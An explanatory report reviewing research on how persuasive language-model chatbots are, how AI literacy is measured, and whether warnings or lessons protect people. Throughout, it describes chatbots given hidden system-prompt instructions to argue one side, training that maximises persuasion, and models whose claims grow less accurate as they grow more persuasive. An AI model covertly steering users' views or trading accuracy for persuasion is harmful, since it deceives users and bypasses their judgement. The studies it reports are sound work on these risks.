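# Persuasive language models and whether AI literacy protects people from their influence

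## What persuasion, AI literacy and protection mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up, draft letters, get advice and talk through decisions. A conversation with a chatbot can change what the user thinks, whether or not anyone intended it to. Researchers study this by having people discuss politics, health or money with a chatbot and recording their opinions before and after.

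The proposed protections include software that detects persuasive text, labels on AI output, warnings, and teaching. Warnings and teaching are often called AI literacy. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) made an early argument for AI literacy, calling public education the best long-term defence. In its quiz game, a language model supplied hints, some of them false, and players followed 459 of the 1,373 false ones. The study did not test any teaching. Visitors to a machine-learning conference were not significantly better at rejecting false hints than a crowd made up mainly of high-school students, which is a reason to doubt the argument, though only 48 of the 314 games came from the conference.

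### Persuasion and manipulation

In this report, persuasion means changing what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) treats persuasion as an umbrella term that covers rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, as well as manipulation and acts that mix the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) builds on that scheme and distinguishes some related concepts. Deception is manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging changes how the options are laid out.

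Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A popular version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits misdirection well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people also call manipulation even though they are usually obvious. The entry also raises the possibility that someone can manipulate using only accurate information, by choosing which facts to present.

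Chatbots make that last case common. A model instructed to argue for one side can present only the true facts that favour it, to a user who thinks the model is neutral. On the hidden-influence view, this is manipulation as long as the user is unaware of the model's aim, and honestly disclosing that aim would make it open advocacy. Most experiments cannot distinguish manipulation from open advocacy. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy". It measures whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and both fair and unfair means may have contributed to the change.

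### How a language model comes to take a side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. When the examples are text, the model predicts the next fragment, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. These stages need not give the model a position to argue for, but a single sentence in the system prompt can. The system prompt is a written instruction that whoever runs the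 chatbot places before the conversation, and users normally do not see it.

Operators can therefore use the same model for tutoring on one website and campaigning on another, so a user who recognises the model still doesn't know what instructions the operator gave it. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, two groups of participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro under different system prompts. Both prompts gave the model a covert goal, but one instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, while the other left the tactics open and instructed it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

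### AI literacy, self-rated and tested

*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) gives the standard definition, drawn from a review of 150 documents: AI literacy is the set of competencies people need to judge AI technologies critically, communicate and work with AI, and use it as a tool in private life and at work. The first competency it lists is telling which technologies use AI. The definition does not require programming skills. It includes critical judgement but does not mention resisting influence, so this report defines AI literacy more narrowly, as knowing how AI systems work, what they get wrong and how they can influence people, well enough to use and judge them.

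Many studies measure AI literacy with the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), which Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) developed with 300 German-speaking adults. People rate their own abilities from 0 to 10. The core facets are using, understanding and detecting AI and thinking about its ethics. Further items cover solving problems with AI, keeping up with it and managing one's feelings about it. Three items concern what Carolus and colleagues call AI persuasion literacy, including "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions."

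A high score on that item could come from a person who is hard to influence or from one who has never noticed being influenced. Carolus and colleagues chose self-ratings on purpose, because psychological theory holds that people's belief in their own ability helps to predict whether they will take up a behaviour, in this case using AI. That is a sound reason if the aim is to forecast who will adopt AI at work. It is a poor one if the aim is to find out who can withstand a persuasive chatbot. Self-rated literacy also went with liking AI: it correlated at .47 with a positive attitude towards it. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one score does not help to predict the other along a straight line.)

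Knowledge tests have right and wrong answers, and in two studies their scores had little relation to how people rated their own AI literacy. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gave 514 adults a test that they cut down to 51 multiple-choice questions. Scores correlated at .58 with a set of established knowledge questions and at .04 with a short form of the MAILS self-rating scale. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked 288 teachers in Taiwan to rate their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". The teachers also answered knowledge questions, such as which of four classroom jobs calls for a chatbot setting that makes its output more varied. The two scores were again only weakly related. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and some were about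 right.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three such correlations and obtained .055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −.047 to .156. All three came from one research programme and used versions of MAILS, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the Taiwanese result, from a different team using different questions, supports the same conclusion. Self-ratings cannot stand in for knowledge, yet 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales that an earlier review had found by mid-2024 relied on them. A good score on a knowledge test does not show that someone resists persuasion either, because measuring resistance requires trying to persuade them.

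### Warnings, lessons and practice

Studies use "literacy" to mean at least three different things. The smallest is a short, general warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present evidence selectively. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a four-sentence warning that takes under a minute to read and teaches almost nothing about how models work.

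*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a tutorial in which learners play the part of a language model in training. They pick the most likely next word, imitate example answers, and then choose the better of two acceptable replies. The tutorial also includes manipulative examples and has learners produce persuasive messages about losing weight, so any effect could come from understanding how models are trained, from the material on persuasion, or from both. Fan and colleagues measured AI literacy with ten self-rated items from MAILS, so it is unclear how much of any gain reflects knowledge and how much reflects confidence.

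The third is practice at spotting techniques. Psychologists have built games against misinformation in which players learn to recognise tricks, such as emotional language, by meeting them in a harmless setting. Fan and colleagues point out that these games cover cues in the content but not the AI source.

This work draws on two older theories. The first is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. It holds that people learn, over a lifetime of advertisements and sales talk, who tries to persuade them and how, and that they use this persuasion knowledge once they recognise an attempt. The second is the idea that recognising an intent to persuade creates resistance. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on this idea, which psychologists had been testing with forewarnings since at least the 1970s.

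William McGuire's inoculation theory, from 1961, is modelled on vaccination. It holds that a person who meets a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with the reasons it fails, builds defences against the full-strength version. Prebunking is the current name for applying this to misinformation. If awareness of the intent to persuade is enough to protect people, a four-sentence warning may suffice, whereas inoculation requires exposure to the arguments or techniques themselves. A lesson on how models are trained does not follow directly from either theory. It also assumes that people who understand where a chatbot's sentences come from will weigh them better.

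### Measuring a change of mind

In most of the experiments, participants first state their position, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to groups, so that the groups differ only by chance in everything except the treatment. Each participant talks with a chatbot instructed to change their position, for at least three exchanges in Orchinik and Rand's studies and at least five in those of Akbulut and colleagues, and then states their position again. An attitude shift is the change in position relative to the change in a comparison group. In this narrow sense, a protection works if protected people shift less than unprotected people who faced the same persuasion, although someone who dismisses good arguments along with bad ones will also shift less.

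To see where the figures come from, suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre. Researchers recruit people who put their support for the charge below 40 and divide them into three groups. The first group talks to a chatbot that argues for the charge. The second does the same after reading a general warning. The third chats with the chatbot about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Shift against the gardening group |
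|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 30 | 32 | 2 | – |
| Persuasion | 30 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
| Warning, then persuasion | 30 | 37 | 7 | 5 |

The chatbot shifted unwarned people by 10 points and warned people by 5. The warning therefore prevented 5 points of persuasion, or half. To compare these results with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers given afterwards have a standard deviation of 20 points, the persuasion is 0.5 standard deviations and the protection is 0.25.

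A percentage reduction doesn't show how many points of persuasion a warning prevented. If the chatbot had shifted people by only 2 points, a warning that prevented 1 of them would also count as a 50 per cent reduction. The size of an effect in standard deviations depends on which standard deviation is used. The starting answers in the example are less spread out because everyone began below 40. If their standard deviation is 10, the same persuasion effect equals one full standard deviation.

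The gardening group moved by 2 points although nobody argued with them. People may reconsider a question because a researcher asked it, or because they saw something in the news. Answers on a 100-point scale also vary by chance, so someone whose settled view is about 42 might answer 35 one day and 49 the next. If a study recruits only people who answer below 40, it will include her on the day she answers 35, and her next answer will probably be higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in a before-and-after study without a comparison group it looks the same as persuasion.

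In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the chatbot tried to move people who started below 40 up and people who started above 60 down, so any drift back towards the middle ran in the same direction as the persuasion. They say that, because of this design, their before-and-after changes are not clean causal estimates of persuasion. Their comparison of warned with unwarned people is clean, since random assignment gives both groups the same drift on average. But when drift runs in the same direction as the persuasion, expressing the warning's effect as a percentage of the raw change understates the protection. For the invented warning, dividing 5 by 12 gives 42 per cent instead of 50.

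The meaning of a result also depends on what the comparison group did. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, that group read information cards that favoured one option, so the study measured how much a conversation adds to slanted reading rather than the chatbot's total influence. Fan and colleagues compared their tutorial with a video on the history of AI.

Some outcomes are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a person donates money or books the hotel that a chatbot features, and studies often report these as odds ratios. The odds of being persuaded are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, and an odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the comparison group's. Fan and colleagues' odds ratio of 0.58 thus means 42 per cent lower odds, but the number of people persuaded falls by a smaller percentage. If 50 in 100 people in the comparison group were persuaded,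 the ratio would correspond to about 37 in 100 in the treated group, or 27 per cent fewer.

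## Measuring how far language models move opinions in conversation

The largest experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive come from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The topics came from a list of 707 political positions, balanced between left and right.

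Participants rated a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing before chatting with a model instructed to argue for that position. They had to complete two exchanges and could continue to ten. On average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes, although the extra time earned them nothing. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also randomised which model people talked to, how it was instructed to argue, whether it had extra training in persuasion and whether it received information about the user, to estimate what each added.

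Conversation persuaded people more than reading a message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation moved people by 3.6 points more. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

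Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training (training that follows pretraining) to make models more persuasive. In one, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment, which made no detectable difference to persuasion. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the models more persuasive, though the gain was much larger for open models, which anyone can download and modify, than for commercial ones.

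| Change to the chatbot | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The paper reports that post-training increased persuasion by up to 51 per cent and prompting by up to 27 per cent. These gains are modest in points. The 27 per cent gain is the increase from 8.3 to 10.6 in the table. For post-training, the 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reports a rise from about 6 points to 9 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. That made it at least as persuasive as a far larger and more expensive version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on commercial chatbots therefore cannot stop a determined campaigner, who can train a small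 model privately.

The estimate for a tenfold increase in computation comes from a line fitted across all the models. Among the commercial models alone, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which were probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. A routine update can change a chatbot's persuasiveness by more than a tenfold increase in computation would, so a test of one version is a poor guide to the next one sold under the same name.

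Personalisation had the smallest effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting score and written reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. These results suggest that tailoring messages to the individual, often the focus of fears about AI persuasion, adds little, at least when it relies on a short profile rather than months of private chats.

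### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including the one to supply facts. Others told the model to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the user's views before arguing. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

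To see why facts did better, the team measured information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 claims, and a version of it with web search scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages, and their results agreed well with the automated ones (correlations of .87 for claim counts and .84 for accuracy). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was .77, but its 95 per cent interval ran from .09 to .99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain from these data alone.

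Most claims were accurate, with 81 per cent scoring above 50, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, while the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 in a typical condition. Those who initially disagreed would move by 26.1 points. With these combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the typical condition. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

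The models seem to make false claims because they make so many claims, and the false ones don't seem to be what persuades people. When the team told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and uses worse ones. If that is right, forcing models to be accurate would protect people from false beliefs, but it might not make the models much less persuasive on topics with many true arguments.

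### AI against expert human persuaders

If a model persuades by producing information quickly, it should have an advantage over even the most skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

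The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group came from a professional fundraising firm, and its members had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

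| Persuader | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments separately, and found none who was reliably more persuasive than AI.

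They then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance, to 9.7. The AI's lead over the debaters, which was 6.0 points when measured only against AI conversations from the same experiment, shrank to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it pools AI conversations from three experiments.)

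When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical message length and speed in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In the first experiment, the debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Conversations with the limited AI lasted about as many exchanges as those with the unrestricted version, so the AI's earlier lead didn't come simply from keeping people talking.

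The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

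This is better evidence than the correlations in the *Science* paper, because here the researchers changed the AI's output directly. But they changed length and speed together, and fewer words also means less of everything else, including examples and explanation. The data also don't show why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The reason matters for teaching, because it is easy to warn people not to be impressed by a long list, but harder to protect them if a single argument in it is what convinces them.

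After the conversation in the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' increase runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

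Giving people more facts of any kind might not have produced this result. In earlier experiments with real UK petitions, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act than at changing their attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the model in the donation experiment to focus on what a donation achieves in practice.

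Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. All participants had agreed to take part in paid conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the attitude experiments. An eight-week field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that these results do not apply directly to everyday life.

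### Voters and campaign advertisements

People's opinions on a policy they have rarely thought about may be easier to change than their choice between presidential candidates. Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters' views of candidates in a *Nature* paper of December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the research, gives the main results. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

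*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. Together, these results suggest that what people are deciding and how settled their views are can matter as much as which model they talk to, so an estimate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

When Lin and colleagues barred the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies they examined, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Most claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

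According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but those tests used different participants and methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with video more directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, they showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video in which an advocate argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

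These figures count people who ended up on one side of a threshold, so they cannot be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also had more time, since they wrote a median of 614 words, which take longer to read than the video lasted. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of people, against an estimated 5.9 per cent for an advertisement. The advertisement estimate comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. There is good evidence that a conversation persuades better than an advertisement, but it is less clear how much better. A campaign would also have to consider how many people will watch a short video but not sit through a debate with a chatbot.

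Chen and colleagues' results on information density do not fit those of the *Science* study. They reused that study's instruction to supply facts, and it produced no overall gain in persuasion. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using named sources and numbers had no significant association with persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest. The suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, since a chatbot could be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

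The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and figures were, and a message can make thirty claims without citing anything. Still, the instruction made sources and figures more prominent without making people more persuaded overall. The volume of information is the best available explanation of why AI persuades better than human experts in text. It doesn't fully explain why one advanced model persuades better than another, and telling a model to use more facts can backfire.

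### What this means for protecting people

In most of these experiments, the most persuasive messages were polite and full of statistics. Someone who has practised spotting emotional language and other manipulative tricks would find little to object to in them, so this skill is not enough to protect people from political persuasion by AI. It may still help against scams or chatbots that try to make people feel guilty.

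After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of .05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Teaching people to trust their instincts about a chatbot's honesty would therefore do little to help them recognize inaccurate claims.

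Checking every claim is impractical. At one minute per claim, checking a typical conversation with the unrestricted AI would take 37 minutes, while the conversation itself took only 14. A person could check the two or three claims that seem most important and treat any error as a reason to distrust the rest. That would not catch accurate claims that mislead by omission, which Rand also warns about in Waldron's account. Looking up the best case for the other side would address omission more directly, though these experiments did not test whether people do this or whether it helps.

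People who rejected everything a chatbot argued would also miss out when it was right. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. For each question, the persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human working for a bonus, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Claude persuaded people more often than the humans did in both cases. It raised quiz takers' accuracy and earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. Ignoring it completely would have prevented the losses but also the gains. In other experiments, chatbots have argued people out of conspiracy theories, another benefit that people would miss if they dismissed everything a chatbot wrote.

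Knowing that a chatbot intends to persuade does not make people immune. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but their opinions still shifted. The experiments had no similar group who did not know, so they cannot show whether knowing reduced the effect.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or a little under a third. Hackenburg and colleagues designed the limit to find out where the AI's advantage came from, but a platform could use a similar one to protect users, including those who had never heard of AI literacy. The chatbot would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and it would be less informative when it was right.

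## Estimating how much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary life

In ordinary life, a chatbot can persuade only the people who end up talking to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it.

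An estimate for a whole population therefore needs a figure for exposure, the share of people a persuasive message or conversation reaches. If the chatbot that argues for the city's driving charge shifts people by 10 points, but only 2 in 100 residents talk to it, average opinion in the city moves by 0.2 points. Exposure can range from almost nobody to almost everybody, so it can change the estimate far more than the choice of model does, and researchers know much less about it.

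### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla published in November 2026 under the title *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. They spent four weeks just getting used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

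The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment from the government to everyone. The instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only when UBI was relevant, as in a chat about jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in survey experiments. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

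Velez and his co-authors chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance, since few Americans have firm views on it and it connects to everyday subjects such as work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one mention of it, but after five weeks only a third had. To raise exposure, they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

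The covert group's attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 per cent of people to the other side, a change that could be due to chance, while the one open conversation moved 21 per cent. The covert and open results come from the same sample and the same questions, so comparing them is much more reliable than comparing a field experiment with another team's laboratory study.

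### Why the covert effect was so small

If the whole effect ran through exposure, dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives about 0.06 standard deviations per exposed person. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068, counting only conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. By either estimate, an exposed person moved less than a fifth as far as someone who had the open conversation.

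Low exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap. It cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of what exposed people read cut it by a further factor of about five. If low exposure had been the only problem, the covert group would have shifted by about 0.18. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. If models persuade mainly through the amount of information they supply, a passing remark is unlikely to persuade much.

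Repeating the remark did not visibly increase its effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats had the most openings for UBI had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views shifted no further. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. The shift was 0.099 among people whose chats included an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, though who fell into this group depended on how they used the assistant.

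Secrecy does not seem to explain why the persuasion was weak. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some participants got a version with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got one instructed to be balanced. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect a difference. The pilot's result is more worrying than the main one for anyone who asks a chatbot about a subject in which its operator has a stake, because the operator doesn't have to find a way to bring it up.

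Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion also carries a commercial risk, because users notice it. The covert group was 0.13 standard deviations more likely than people with the ordinary assistant to feel that their assistant was trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, and the group used the assistant about as much as everyone else did. But the researchers were paying for weekly conversations, so this usage doesn't show whether dissatisfied users of a commercial product would have left.

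It is unclear whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in other cases. The payments and added features created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would, and people's views of a presidential candidate are harder to change than their views of UBI. But a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of merely instructing it to, steer which sources its search results draw on, or slant many topics a little. The experiment tested one issue and one restrained instruction, so it is good evidence against the fear that a hidden sentence in a system prompt can quietly change a population's views, but much weaker evidence about more ambitious attempts.

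### What it costs to persuade a voter

Campaigns already pay to reach people, so another way to judge the danger is to ask whether chatbots would make persuasion cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot ($48 to $75 in the published version of the paper), compared with $100 by conventional advertising. They divided the cost of one view or conversation by the share of people whose opinion it would permanently change.

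One estimate of how much AI persuasion reaches people started from an experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. For both, the increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also worked out what conversations would cost on Prolific, where people take part in studies for money.

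| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The result depends on the third column, which shows how much of the survey effect remains in real life. Survey participants have to watch a video attentively, unlike people on YouTube, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its survey effect an advertisement would keep. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep 100 per cent of their effect. With the median answer, an advertisement would change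 the minds of 0.7 per cent of viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots kept only half of their effect, their cost would rise to about $96 to $148 per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call their work a bounding exercise. It does not show that chatbots are the cheaper method, although many people quote it that way. It also measures support for a policy rather than votes. However, it may understate how persuasive newer chatbots are. The paper's chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which persuaded no better than videos, and newer models have since outdone a campaign video in a similar test.

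Besides its cost, a chatbot campaign is limited by how many people will talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 minds. Chen and his co-authors estimate 21,000 for a month of YouTube advertising that reaches 42 million people, so the totals do not clearly favour YouTube advertising over the chatbot. But people may respond more readily to a university's invitation than to a campaign's, which would make the chatbot figure too high.

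### The argument that attention is the bottleneck

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the difficult part. He argues that this difficulty will limit AI persuasion for good purposes as well as bad. A chatbot that could talk people into giving up smoking would face the same obstacle as one that worked for a cult.

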